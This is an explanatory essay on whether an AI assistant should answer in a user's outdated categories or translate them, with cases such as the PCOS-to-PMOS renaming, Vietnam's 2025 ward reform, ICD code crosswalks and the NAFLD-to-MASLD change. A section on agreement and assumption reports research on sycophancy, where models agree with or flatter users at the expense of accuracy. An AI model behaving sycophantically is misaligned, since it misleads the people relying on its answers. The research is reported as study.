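# Should an AI assistant keep a user's outdated categories or translate them?

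## What makes a category outdated, and what an assistant can do with it

People ask questions using the categories they learned, such as the name of a disease, a district or a statute, and some of those categories have since changed. The assistant can answer in the user's terms, translate the question into current ones, or ask which the user wants, and the choice sometimes changes the answer.

A user might ask, "Does PCOS raise my risk of diabetes?" PCOS is polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal and metabolic condition that affects about one in eight women of reproductive age. In May 2026 an international consensus of medical and patient organisations renamed it polyendocrine metabolic ovarian syndrome, or PMOS. The user probably heard "PCOS" from a doctor, and almost everything written about the condition before that month uses the old name. The answer is yes under either name, but the assistant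 still has to decide which name to use and whether to mention the other.

### Words, categories and classifications

A word, the category it names, and the classification that contains the category can each change separately. "PCOS" is a word. The category is the set of cases to which the word applies, defined here by diagnostic criteria: an adult needs at least two of three features (raised androgens, disturbed ovulation, and a typical ovarian appearance on ultrasound or a hormone level that stands in for it). The classification is the whole scheme, such as the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the World Health Organization's (WHO) system of diagnostic codes. The change from "PCOS" to "PMOS" replaced the word but kept the category, and the classification had not yet been updated. *Terminology Update and Summary PCOS to PMOS* (2026), from MCHRI, the Monash University research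 centre that led the renaming, told clinicians that the criteria and treatment remain the same and that talks with the WHO about ICD coding were still under way.

People who maintain classifications professionally keep these levels separate. SNOMED CT is a clinical vocabulary for electronic health records. Under SNOMED International's *changes to components*, its editors can retire a term as outdated without retiring the concept behind it. According to SNOMED International's *Concept Inactivation*, they retire the concept itself when correcting an error might change the meaning, but not when the error is a spelling mistake.

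A word can also survive while the category it names changes, which is harder to spot. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "motion", which an Aristotelian physicist uses to explain changes of quality and a Newtonian uses to explain the mechanics of projectiles. Vietnam created many such words on July 1, 2025, when it cut its 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 wards with 3,321. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) matches old wards to new ones, and in 1,641 of its pairs a merged ward keeps the name of one of the wards that went into it. A user who types such a name may mean the old ward, which no longer exists as a unit. Because the name is still current, an assistant that only checks words against a list of retired names will miss all of these cases.

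### How a category goes out of date

An *outdated category* is a class or label that the body or field responsible for it has renamed, redrawn, replaced or dropped. Its *successor category* is the current category or categories that replaced all or part of it.

In the mildest case, only the name has changed. Examples are PCOS and "whitelist", which many software projects have renamed "allowlist".

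Often, though, a new name comes with a new boundary. Non-alcoholic fatty liver disease became metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease in 2023. Dalamaga (2026) explains in *What's in a name?* that doctors had defined the old category by what it excluded, while the new one requires at least one cardiometabolic risk factor. Almost all patients with the old diagnosis have been found to meet the new definition too, but the definitions do not guarantee this. In Vietnam, hardly any of the ward changes were plain renamings. Of the 10,566 pairs of old and new wards, five are one-to-one changes of name or type, 127 record no change, and the rest are mergers and divisions.

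An authority can also repeal a category on a fixed date. Vietnam's districts ended this way and have no successors, while China's Contract Law ended when the Civil Code replaced it in 2021. Courts generally judge events by the law in force when the events happened, so a repealed legal category may still belong to the *governing classification*, the version of a classification that decides the case at hand.

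Finally, a field may discover that a category refers to nothing real. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning materials give off a substance called phlogiston, which does not exist. By contrast, only the name of PCOS is mistaken, since the "cysts" are small follicles that have stopped developing. The condition is real, and the diagnostic criteria identify it.

A category is outdated when a responsible body has replaced it, even if the new name has critics, as PMOS does. An editorial for general practitioners, *From PCOS to PMOS* (2026), objects that "polyendocrine" suggests the failure of several independent glands, which does not happen, and that "metabolic" may stigmatise lean patients whose metabolism is normal. Others had earlier wanted to keep "PCOS" for the mainly reproductive form of the condition and find a different name for the metabolic one. These objections are a reason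 for an assistant not to present the new name as beyond dispute, but they do not undo the decision to adopt it. If no responsible body has made a decision, the category is merely contested, and an assistant that replaces it is taking a side in the dispute.

A category can also be informal without being outdated. "Heart attack" is a lay term for myocardial infarction that has never been retired, and a user who says it needs no correction. PCOS is between current and outdated for now, because the planned change to PMOS includes a three-year transition in which both names are acceptable. The international guideline will switch to PMOS alone in 2028.

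### Five responses

An assistant that meets an outdated category has five options, shown here on the question about diabetes.

| Response | What the assistant does | On the opening question |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Answers in the user's category without comment | "Yes, PCOS raises the risk of type 2 diabetes." |
| Gloss | Answers in the user's category and adds a short note on the current one | "Yes, PCOS (renamed PMOS in 2026) raises the risk of type 2 diabetes." |
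| Open translation | Answers in the current category and says that the terms have changed | "Yes, PMOS, which is the new name for PCOS, raises the risk of type 2 diabetes." |
| Silent translation | Answers in the current category without saying so | "Yes, PMOS raises the risk of type 2 diabetes." |
| Ask | Finds out which category the user wants | "Should I use the older name, PCOS, or the current one, PMOS?" |

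For this question the gloss looks best. It adds only a few words and helps the user look further. Dalamaga advises researchers to search under both names because the existing evidence uses the old one, and the same advice applies to patients searching online. Keeping "PCOS" is also accurate. Silent translation serves the user worst, because someone who has never seen "PMOS" may take it for a different disease. Asking wastes a turn when the answer is the same either way.

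The order changes once a boundary has moved. Someone with an old Vietnamese address needs the new ward and province to post a parcel, but the old ones to make sense of a deed from 2019. Keeping the user's category without comment can send the parcel astray, so it is worth asking what the address is for. Both kinds of translation are forms of *recasting*, which means they change the categories a request uses and possibly the question itself. A *faithful translation* preserves what the user asked about and discloses whatever the change of categories lost or added.

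### Why a model holds old and new categories at once

A language model learns from text and has no register of current categories to consult. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) describe the stages of training in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. In pre-training, developers train the model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing from many years. They then fine-tune it on instructions paired with good responses. Next, in preference alignment, human or automated raters compare answers, and the developers adjust the model towards the kind the raters preferred.

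A model learns the old category from what people wrote before the change and the new one from what they wrote after it. Predicting text does not require the model to mark either as retired. In a small demonstration, *From Codebases to LLMs* (2026) hid a renamed or soon-to-be-renamed word in source code and had four leading models guess it. When the hidden word was "whitelist", they tended to return "allowlist" or "allow". Across one group of 14 functions, the old term was seldom the models' first guess but was often among their top three.

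A model's training text also ends at some date, called the *knowledge cutoff*. A model whose text ends in April 2026 can learn of PMOS only from a web search or from the user. The real cutoff may differ from the one a developer announces. *Dated Data* (2024) presents a way to find it by measuring how well a model predicts newspaper articles from each month and identifying when its predictions get worse. Users seldom take the cutoff into account. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) records six conversations in which people asked for the "latest" version of a software library as if the model kept up with releases. In some of them the model gave no warning, and one user discovered only after debugging that the code relied on an outdated version.

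### Agreement and assumption

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy. Researchers have mostly blamed preference alignment, reasoning that raters like agreement. Yang and colleagues tested three open models on three benchmarks at each stage of training and found that sycophancy was largely in place before preference alignment. The fine-tuned models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference alignment, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons.

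An assistant would be sycophantic if it agreed that PCOS consists of cysts because the user seems sure of it. Keeping the word "PCOS" is not sycophantic, since it doesn't make the answer less accurate.

A *false presupposition* is something untrue that a question takes for granted. "How do I get rid of the cysts in PCOS?" contains one, while "Does PCOS raise my risk of diabetes?" only uses the same outdated name. An assistant that treats every old term as a mistaken belief will therefore correct people who have made no mistake. But models still often miss real false presuppositions. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, built questions from about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. Reasoning models from 2025, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, failed to challenge between 26%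 and 42% of the false presuppositions.

### Two opposite errors

*Under-translation* means keeping the old category when the current one would change the right answer. Phan and Nguyen found this in their study of 67 models. At least 20 of the models knew about the Vietnamese reform, yet 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone for at most 11% of plain questions about old addresses. Adding a post-reform date to the question raised that share to as much as 100% for some models. Not every old answer is a clear error, because a question that names an abolished district can be read as asking about the old map. When Phan and Nguyen used the new ward names instead, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 mostly put the new province first, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old one for 82% of the names that had existed before the reform.

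The problem is subtler in medicine. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by giving them an old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the revision in 98% of cases but fully applied it in 78%. Models also dropped conditions or misjudged how strong the new advice was, so much of that gap is not strictly a failure to translate old advice into new. In the small model that the team studied most closely, about 6% of responses kept outdated content.

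*Over-translation* means applying the current category where the old one governs or is what the user needs. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, had nine models pick the applicable provisions for Chinese civil cases from before and after the 2021 Civil Code. All nine scored above 70% where the Code applied and below 25% where the earlier statutes did. When shown a provision on its own, the same models identified which version it came from at least 88% of the time, so ignorance does not explain the gap.

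So models tend to use the old map of Vietnam but the new law of China. Timing may be the reason. The Civil Code had been in force for years before these models were trained, so much had been written about it, while the Vietnamese reform came close to many models' training cutoffs. Phan and Nguyen did not measure training data, so this remains a guess, but it is a reason against any general instruction to prefer either the newer or the older category.

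Such an instruction can also make models translate too much. The date that fixed under-translation in Vietnam led Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 to assign wards that had stayed in their province to a neighbouring one, which lowered accuracy by 18 to 21 points. GPT-6 and several Claude models did not make this error on the same questions, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 lost 22 points when the question was about the ward itself and the ward had kept its name.

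Research on false assumptions in users' questions shows the same trade-off. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) found that methods that caught more false assumptions also wrongly "corrected" more true ones. In one test on questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash, working without reference documents, rejected 93 of 100 false assumptions but accepted only 38 of 116 true ones. Whether checking helps overall therefore depends on how common false assumptions are. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 real user questions by hand and found a false assumption in about 13. When they weighted their scores to match that share, simply answering the question did best overall. They expect the share to be higher where lay people ask about medicine or law, which would make checking more useful there.

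Training a model to resist users' suggestions may also make it less likely to accept correct new information. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, measured how often models changed an answer when a user or a credible source suggested a different one. Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time and the credible source 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 followed them 78% and 98% of the time. System prompts that warned models against deferring to the user lowered both rates. A model whose training text ends before May 2026 depends on this kind of updating to recognize the term PMOS. If it has learned to resist suggestions, it may well tell a user who mentions PMOS that no such condition exists.

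## How old and new categories map onto each other

To translate an old category, an assistant has to know which new categories now contain its members. A *crosswalk* is a table that lists these for each old category. Health agencies publish crosswalks for diagnostic codes, and India has one for the sections of its former penal code.

Mathematically, a crosswalk is a relation between a set of old categories and a set of new ones. It pairs an old category with a new one if some case could belong to both. Each category can appear in one pair, several pairs or none, which gives five basic shapes.

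On October 1, 2015, for example, the United States switched from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM, its own versions of the ninth and tenth revisions of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The old version had about 14,500 diagnosis codes, and the new one has about 70,000. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published the General Equivalence Mappings (GEMs) to connect the two versions, with one file for each direction. The guide to these files, the National Center for Health Statistics' *Diagnosis Code Set General Equivalence Mappings* (2018), warns that the GEMs "are not crosswalks", by which it means simple tables that give each code a single counterpart.

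### The five shapes

In a *one-to-one* correspondence, the old category has one successor, and that successor has no other predecessor. Examples are PCOS and PMOS, and the old and new codes for an obstructed bile duct. If the two categories have the same boundaries, translation loses nothing in either direction. But a table that pairs two categories shows only that they overlap, so their boundaries may still differ.

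In a *merger*, one new category replaces several old ones. ICD-9-CM had seven codes for a primary tuberculosis infection, depending on whether and how a laboratory had confirmed it. ICD-10-CM has one, A15.7. Translating an old code to A15.7 loses this detail, so someone must supply it to translate back. Asperger's syndrome merged into autism spectrum disorder, so an answer about autism spectrum disorder also covers many people the user did not ask about.

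A *split* is the reverse, with one old category divided into several new ones. The old code 599.72 covered all blood in the urine that is visible only under a microscope. Three codes replaced it, one for a "benign essential" form, one for an asymptomatic form and one for everything else. Translating from old to new loses nothing that the user said, but it requires a detail that the old code never contained, and somebody has to find it in the medical record. Translating from new to old drops that detail.

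*Partial overlap* is awkward to translate. An old category has several successors, and at least one of them also contains members of another old category. Most pregnancy codes overlap this way because ICD-9-CM sorted complications by whether the patient gave birth during that episode of care, while ICD-10-CM sorts them by trimester. An old "antepartum" code doesn't show the trimester, and a new "third trimester" code doesn't show whether the patient gave birth during that episode. Translating in either direction therefore loses a fact the original code recorded and requires one it didn't.

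Finally, an old category can have *no successor*. CMS's *General Equivalence Mappings* gives the example of the old procedure code for an autopsy, which has no reasonable translation in the new codes. Vietnam's abolished districts are another example. An assistant cannot restate a question about such a category in current terms, so it has to answer in the old ones or explain that the category is gone. Translating from new to old has the same problem when a new category has no predecessor. ICD-10-CM introduced codes for patients who take too little of a prescribed drug, and a search of older records by code cannot find these patients. The cases themselves may well exist without a category. Hospitals still perform autopsies, for example, although some abandoned categories, such as phlogiston, never described anything real.

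Some old codes map to two new codes that must always be used together, although the mapping looks like a split. For example, the old code 115.11, for meningitis caused by the fungus *Histoplasma duboisii*, maps to one new code for the fungal infection and another for the meningitis. An assistant that treats the two as alternatives will give only half the diagnosis.

### Labels for the links

A bare pair leaves out how closely the two categories match, so standards add labels. SKOS, the Simple Knowledge Organization System, is a web standard for publishing thesauri and classifications. The W3C's *SKOS Reference*, from the consortium that sets the web's technical standards, defines five mapping relations:

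- *exactMatch*: the two concepts are, with high confidence, interchangeable across a wide range of search applications.
- *closeMatch*: they are similar enough to be interchangeable in some search applications.
- *broadMatch*: the second concept is broader than the first.
- *narrowMatch*: the second concept is narrower than the first.
- *relatedMatch*: the two are associated, but neither sits above the other in a hierarchy.

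Only exactMatch is transitive, meaning that if A is an exact match for B, and B for C, then A is an exact match for C. The W3C did not make closeMatch transitive because small differences can add up over a chain of translations. Mapping Commons' *How to pick the right mapping predicates* notes that a program may be allowed to merge two concepts on an exactMatch but not on a closeMatch. An assistant needs some caution even with exact matches, because two categories can be interchangeable for finding documents but not for giving advice.

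The GEMs use three flags instead. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *General Equivalence Mappings Documentation for Technical Users* defines them by a code's "complete meaning", which is everything a coder would correctly file under it, including cases that appear only in the notes or the index. The *approximate* flag is off only when two codes have equivalent complete meanings and translate only to each other in both files. The *no map* flag marks a code without an acceptable translation. The *combination* flag marks translations that need several codes together, as with the fungal meningitis, and two further digits show which codes combine.

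Categories with identical titles may not cover the same things. Both versions have a code called "Other specified bacterial diseases", but the new version's code includes rhinoscleroma, a chronic infection of the nose that had its own code in the old version. Any category called "other" can change without being renamed, because it covers whatever the other categories leave out.

| Shape | SKOS relation from old to new | GEM entry from old to new |
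|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | exactMatch, or closeMatch if the boundaries differ a little | One row, approximate flag off |
| Merger | broadMatch | One row, approximate flag on |
| Split | narrowMatch to each successor | One or more rows, approximate flag on |
| Partial overlap | No label of its own | One or more rows, approximate flag on |
| No successor | No label of its own | No target code, no map flag on |

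Neither standard gives an assistant everything it needs. The approximate flag does not show whether the successor is broader, narrower or merely overlapping. SKOS mapping relations show whether it is broader or narrower, but not whether it merely overlaps, and they cannot require two successors together.

### How often the mapping is ambiguous

Published rates differ widely because they measure different things. Niyirora (2021), in *Entropic measures of complexity in a new medical coding system*, found that in each direction, at least 75% of diagnosis codes in the 2015 GEMs had only one candidate. A code's only candidate may still be an approximate match. *Mapping ICD-10 and ICD-10-CM Codes to Phecodes* reports that over 90% of the new-to-old mappings in the 2009 version were approximate. Both figures can hold because most new codes map to a single, broader old code.

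The old-to-new file also omits some splits. When the new version has both specific codes and a general one, the compilers normally list only the general one. The old code 902.41, for an injury to a renal artery, maps only to "unspecified injury of unspecified renal artery", although the new version has separate codes for the left and right arteries. Partly for this reason, the old-to-new file maps to just 24% of the new codes, while the new-to-old file maps to 70% of the old ones. These figures come from *Transition to international classification of disease version 10, clinical modification* (Caskey, Abutahoun and colleagues, 2018).

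Caskey and colleagues used both files to sort the old codes that internists in Illinois had billed to Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. About 34% of the codes had an equivalent, 26% split, 12% merged and 2% had no successor. Another 25% were "convoluted", meaning several old and new codes were tangled together, which roughly corresponds to partial overlap. The convoluted share was below 10% in haematology and above 60% in obstetrics. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* cites two other analyses of Illinois data, in which the convoluted share was 36% for diagnoses and 55% for procedures.

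A convoluted mapping can still preserve clinical meaning. Four internists on the same team reviewed 295 common codes, most of them with convoluted mappings, and judged that 56% had a consistent translation. In 12%, the translation lost a clinically important detail. For example, angina brought on by lying down became "other forms of angina pectoris". In 13%, the meaning changed, as when pain in multiple joints became pain in an unspecified joint. In most of the rest, the new codes added a distinction that was unclear or clinically irrelevant. The doctors' initial agreement was moderate, at 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so even experts comparing both codes can disagree about whether a translation is faithful.

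In *Assessing the impact of transitioning to 11th revision of the International Classification*, Nikiema, Thiam and colleagues (2024) mapped 29,172 ICD-10-CM codes to ICD-11. About 85% had one match, 12% had several and 3% had none. When the team recoded the same hospital stays in ICD-11, the average Charlson index, a score for how serious a patient's accompanying illnesses are, rose from 1.78 to 1.92. For a different set of stays, coded in ICD-9-CM and translated through ICD-10-CM first, it rose from 1.37 to 1.63. A larger shift after two translations is what one would expect if errors add up, but the comparison is not clean because the stays were different.

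### What an old label leaves undecided

Counting successors treats them all as equally likely. If 98% of an old category went to one successor, the old label leaves little doubt, but an even division between two leaves a great deal. *Conditional entropy* measures this doubt in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For a single old category, the formula is

H(new | old) = −Σ p × log₂ p

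where p is the share of the old category's members that went to each successor, and Σ means adding up over all the successors. Suppose that the members of an old category divide 60/30/10 among three successors. The calculation is

(0.6 × 0.74) + (0.3 × 1.74) + (0.1 × 3.32) ≈ 1.30 bits.

If an old category were divided equally among three new ones, knowing the old label would leave 1.58 bits of uncertainty about the new one, the most possible with three categories. One-to-one correspondences and mergers leave no uncertainty, because the old label determines the new one. The uncertainty for a whole crosswalk is the average across the old categories, weighted by how often people use each one.

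The reverse quantity, H(old | new), measures the information lost by translating old categories into new ones. It is zero for a clean split and positive for a merger. Both quantities are positive when the categories partially overlap.

Niyirora applied a version of this measure to the GEMs, taking the logarithm of the number of valid translations and counting a required combination of codes as one translation. For diagnosis codes, the average uncertainty was 0.30 bits from old to new and 0.07 from new to old, but the most ambiguous old code had 9.06 bits, or more than 500 possible translations. Old procedure codes averaged 3.03 bits, equivalent to choosing among about eight equally likely codes. Because this method treats all the listed translations as equally likely, it gives the most uncertainty there could be among them. It doesn't count translations that the compilers left out, such as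 those for the left and right renal arteries.

The measure is only as accurate as the shares used to calculate it. Chen, Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *Leveraging Shannon Entropy to Validate the Transition between ICD-10 and ICD-11*, assigned the shares in three ways: equally, by the similarity of the codes' titles, and at random. None of these reflects how patients actually divide among the successor codes, which an assistant would need to know to judge how likely a guess is to be right.

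### When to ask and when to answer

A split matters only if the right answer differs between the successors. In the 60/30/10 example, if the two larger successors lead to the same answer, the division between answers is 90/10, and the assistant's uncertainty about the answer falls from 1.30 bits to 0.47. If all three lead to the same answer, the assistant can reply without knowing which successor applies.

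The National Center for Health Statistics makes the same point about translating new codes into old ones. The new code for toxic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by a harmful substance, maps to three old codes. If an insurer's older software puts all three in the same group, any of them will do.

Whether a split matters depends on the question. The old code for "other and unspecified" high blood fats became separate codes for "other" and "unspecified". According to Caskey and colleagues, a practising doctor would see no obvious difference between them, so a patient who asks about diet can have one answer. But insurers may pay different amounts for the two codes, and a researcher looking for all these patients has to search for both.

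Even when the answers differ, a clarifying question takes up the user's time. A simple rule is to ask when the chance of picking the wrong successor, multiplied by the harm from that error, outweighs the inconvenience of asking. The harm is zero if the error doesn't change the answer. When asking isn't justified, the assistant should answer for all the successors or gloss the old term.

Suppose the addresses in an old Vietnamese ward were divided 60/30/10 among three new wards, and answering a question takes the user one minute. If the assistant picks the largest ward, it will be wrong 40% of the time. A lost parcel might take up an hour of the user's time, so guessing would waste 0.4 × 60 = 24 minutes on average, and the assistant should ask for the street. If the user only wants a note for a family history, an error might waste two minutes, or 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 minutes on average. That is less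 than the minute a question takes, so it is better to name all three wards. Asking saves time on average only when an error would waste more than two and a half minutes.

Whether to ask the user depends on how harmful an error would be, as well as on entropy. When an old category splits 99/1 between two new ones, only 0.08 bits of uncertainty remain. But if the rare error is as harmful as losing 1,000 minutes, the expected loss is 10 minutes, and asking is worthwhile. This could happen with a drug that is safe for nearly everyone in an old diagnostic category but dangerous for the rest.

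Asking also helps only if the user knows the answer. A patient with an old record of microscopic blood in the urine may not know which of the three new codes applies. If only half of users could say, asking would prevent at most half of the expected error, so the assistant should weigh only that half against the inconvenience of asking. Answering for all three codes is often better in such a case, though it becomes impractical when there are hundreds.

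### The round-trip check

An assistant can easily test a translation by converting the old category to the new one and back, then checking whether the result matches the original. The old code for tuberculosis confirmed by microscopy fails this test because it translates to A15.7, which could translate back to any of seven codes. This kind of failure shows that old categories were merged or that the old and new ones only partly overlap, and the assistant should tell the user which distinction has been lost.

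Passing the check proves much less. If an assistant translates the old code for an injury to a renal artery as a laceration of the *right* renal artery, the translation passes even if the injury was to the left artery, because the new code leads back to the old one. In any clean split, every successor, including a wrong one, leads back to the same old category.

A translation can also be wrong when there is only one candidate in each direction. One old code for placenta praevia, a condition in which the placenta lies over the cervix, leaves unspecified whether the patient gave birth during that episode of care. The corresponding new code leaves the trimester unspecified. HHS acknowledges that "unspecified" pregnancy codes in the two systems are not equivalent, but the GEMs translate them only to each other, mainly to limit the number of alternatives. If a patient in her third trimester has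 the old code, her translated record will list the trimester as unspecified. Translating back restores the original code, so a round-trip check does not detect the problem.

*Beyond General Equivalency Mappings (GEMs)* describes a similar problem with "old myocardial infarction", meaning a past heart attack. The GEMs treat the two codes as an exact match, but the two versions set different thresholds for when a heart attack becomes "old", so one that falls between the thresholds counts as old in only one version.

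A round-trip check misses bad pairings because it uses the same crosswalk in both directions and so repeats the error on the way back. To find these errors, someone has to compare the definitions or check whether particular cases belong to both categories. A benchmark that scored models only on round trips would miss them too.

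## Medical diagnoses and the advice that depends on them

Doctors use a diagnosis to decide which tests, treatments and warnings a patient needs. When a medical body changes a diagnosis, an assistant has to work out whether the advice changes too. The answer depends on the condition: PCOS only changed its name, non-alcoholic fatty liver disease got a new definition, and Asperger's disorder merged into a broader diagnosis.

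### PCOS: a new name for the same patients

The renaming of PCOS to PMOS in May 2026 did not change the diagnostic criteria or treatment, so advice that patients had already received still held. The international guideline now uses "PMOS" in its introduction but "PMOS/PCOS" in its recommendations, because researchers had gathered the evidence under the old name. According to MCHRI, the technical report and references were not changed. An assistant can likewise use the new name in its own explanations and leave the titles of older studies as they are.

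For publications, health records and trial registries, Dalamaga recommends writing "PMOS, formerly PCOS" for several years. This open translation suits texts whose readers may know either name. For a patient who has just typed "PCOS", a gloss that starts with that word is better. Mass General Brigham's *PCOS to PMOS* (2026), a US hospital group's page for patients, also gives the old name first and then explains the new one.

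The risk that patients would mistake PMOS for a different disease also influenced the choice of name. *Polyendocrine metabolic ovarian syndrome, the new name for polycystic ovary syndrome* (Teede, Bahri Khomami and colleagues, 2026) describes how the name was chosen, using 14,360 survey responses from patients and health professionals. Among respondents, 86% of patients and 71% of professionals supported a new, accurate name, while 20% of patients and 40% of professionals supported keeping the acronym PCOS but changing the words it stands for. Marketing advisers recommended a name similar to the old one, presented as an update, because a completely different name would imply a new condition.

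The new name can also mislead an assistant that takes it literally. None of the three diagnostic criteria is metabolic. Teede and colleagues put the share of patients with insulin resistance at 85%, or 75% among lean women, so a sizeable minority don't have it. Telling a woman without insulin resistance that she can't have PMOS would repeat an error that the old name encouraged, which was ruling out the condition when an ultrasound showed no "cysts". Dalamaga warns doctors against that error, describing an adolescent with severe acne, irregular periods and raised androgens.

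Critics have given some reasons to keep mentioning the old name. Aleksejeva‐Zagura, Laudański and colleagues (2026), in *The PCOS‐to‐PMOS shift in the broader history of nomenclature changes*, argue that the word "metabolic" may draw attention away from the reproductive side of the condition. They also fear that doctors will overlook lean patients and those without raised androgens, who are relatively common in East Asian, Mediterranean and Middle Eastern populations.

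Aleksejeva‐Zagura and colleagues add that nobody has shown that renaming a disease by itself improves diagnosis or treatment. Their best example of a measurable effect comes from Japan, where psychiatrists replaced a stigmatising name for schizophrenia in 2002. Over three years, the share of patients who learned their diagnosis rose from 36.7% to 69.7%, but clinicians also received training and new guidelines in that period. Explaining a new name also takes time. Purely as an illustration, they calculate that adding two minutes to each of 10 million consultations would take about 333,000 hours of clinicians' time.

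A commentary on Medical Brief, a South African news site for health professionals, objects to losing the name PCOS because many people used it to understand their bodies and to find support from doctors and other patients. It also expresses concern that the change will add to the confusion. An assistant that removes "PCOS" from its answers could make patient support groups harder to find. This is a good reason to use the gloss, but not to hide the new name from patients who will soon see it at the clinic.

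A clinician coding a record, unlike the patient, may need the new name translated back into the old one. The chart may already say "PMOS", but the ICD-10 entry, E28.2, is for polycystic ovarian syndrome. An assistant should make that translation until the classification changes. Dalamaga wants coordinated crosswalks for such cases, as the General Equivalence Mappings provided for an entire classification.

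Researchers need both names. *Medicine–Food Homology Bioactives for Polyendocrine Metabolic Ovarian Syndrome*, a 2026 review, searched for both and used "PMOS" throughout. *Updated Overview of the Geographical Prevalence of Polycystic Ovary Syndrome*, from the same year, kept "PCOS" for consistency with existing research. Either choice works as long as readers can tell that both names refer to the same condition.

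Older studies can also mislead in a less obvious way, because the criteria for PCOS changed several times while the name stayed the same. In 1990, the US National Institutes of Health required both raised androgens and infrequent or absent periods. The Rotterdam criteria of 2003 required any two of three features, so they included some patients with normal androgens. A study of "PCOS" from 1995 may therefore describe a narrower group than one from 2010. When a researcher asks an assistant to compare the two, it is more important for the assistant to note the criteria than the name.

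### Fatty liver disease: a new definition for nearly the same patients

The 2023 definition of metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease (MASLD) requires fat in the liver and at least one of five risk factors: excess weight or waist size, raised blood sugar, raised blood pressure, raised triglycerides, or low HDL cholesterol. Like the definition of non-alcoholic fatty liver disease (NAFLD) it replaced, it excludes other causes, such as heavy drinking.

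Very few patients lose their diagnosis as a result. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing similarities and differences between NAFLD, MAFLD, and MASLD*, applied both definitions to 3,035 American adults with liver scans. They found NAFLD in 38.01% and MASLD in 37.90%. Everyone with MASLD also had NAFLD, and only 0.30% of those with NAFLD did not meet the definition of MASLD. By the entropy measure, an old NAFLD label leaves about 0.03 bits of uncertainty about the new label.

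Ghodrati, Zhang and Mahmud (2026), in *MetALD*, cite several studies in which between 98% and 99.8% of NAFLD patients met the new definition of MASLD. The people who wrote the definition intended this overlap, to preserve decades of research on NAFLD. An assistant can therefore apply most findings about NAFLD to MASLD, as long as it tells the user which name the study used.

It can't do the same with MAFLD, a name another group of experts proposed in 2020. MAFLD doesn't exclude people who drink heavily or have viral hepatitis. In Zou and colleagues' sample, 9.37% of people with MAFLD had neither NAFLD nor MASLD, and all of them drank excessively or had hepatitis C. A clinician may reasonably describe the three acronyms to a patient as successive names for one disease, but a researcher who pools studies of all three will mix different groups.

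The largest practical change concerns alcohol. The 2023 scheme introduced a separate category, metabolic dysfunction and alcohol-associated liver disease (MetALD), for people who have fat in the liver, have at least one of the risk factors, and drink 20 to 50 grams of alcohol a day if they are women or 30 to 60 grams if they are men. People who drink more are diagnosed with alcohol-associated liver disease, whatever their other risk factors. Zou and colleagues found MetALD in 3.33% of adults.

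None of these people met the definition of NAFLD, which also excluded women who drank at least 20 grams of alcohol a day and men who drank at least 30. But doctors often gave the label to people with both kinds of risk. Ghodrati and colleagues cite estimates that between 10% and 55% of patients diagnosed with MASLD substantially under-report their drinking. The figure of 0.03 bits holds only if people's drinking is recorded accurately, so the real uncertainty is larger.

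Suppose a man with type 2 diabetes drinks 40 grams of alcohol a day, nearly three standard American drinks, but his old records say "NAFLD" because he once told his doctor that he hardly drank. If he asks an assistant about NAFLD and it substitutes "MASLD", it will put him in the wrong category. That hardly matters if he only wants to know what fat in the liver means. But if he asks whether he can keep drinking, or whether he qualifies for a trial of a MASLD drug, the assistant should first ask how much he drinks.

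The answer may also go out of date. Ghodrati and colleagues describe a Danish study of more than 1,000 people in which over 30% had changed category after two years, mainly because their drinking had changed or they no longer met the criteria for fatty liver disease. Among those who started with MetALD or alcohol-associated disease, more than 60% had. A crosswalk only maps old definitions to new ones, so it can't account for changes in the people themselves.

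For most patients, the best response is to translate the old term openly. *The importance of patient engagement in the multimodal treatment of MASLD* (Boeckmans, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) advises doctors to explain the change of name from NAFLD to MASLD to patients. Patients with an old diagnosis of NAFLD need the word "MASLD" to find current information, and those newly diagnosed with MASLD will still find leaflets about NAFLD. The new name also drops "fatty" and "alcoholic", which some patients find stigmatising, so an assistant has a reason to use it after explaining the link.

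A coder can use only the codes that a classification contains, and Ghodrati and colleagues note that ICD-10 has no code for MetALD. An assistant should tell the coder this and help document the diagnosis in words, rather than offer a related code as if it were an exact match.

Researchers should search for all three names and check how each study measured alcohol use, because small differences in method can greatly change the results. In a study of American veterans with cirrhosis that Ghodrati and colleagues discuss, 64.2% of patients counted as having MetALD when any alcohol use plus any risk factor was enough for the label. The figure was 4.7% when the researchers classed all excessive drinkers as having alcohol-associated disease.

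### Asperger's disorder: a merger

DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's 2013 manual of mental disorders, merged Asperger's disorder, autistic disorder and related diagnoses into autism spectrum disorder. The previous edition, DSM-IV, had reserved "Asperger's" for people with social difficulties and restricted or repetitive behaviour who had shown no significant delay in early language or cognitive development.

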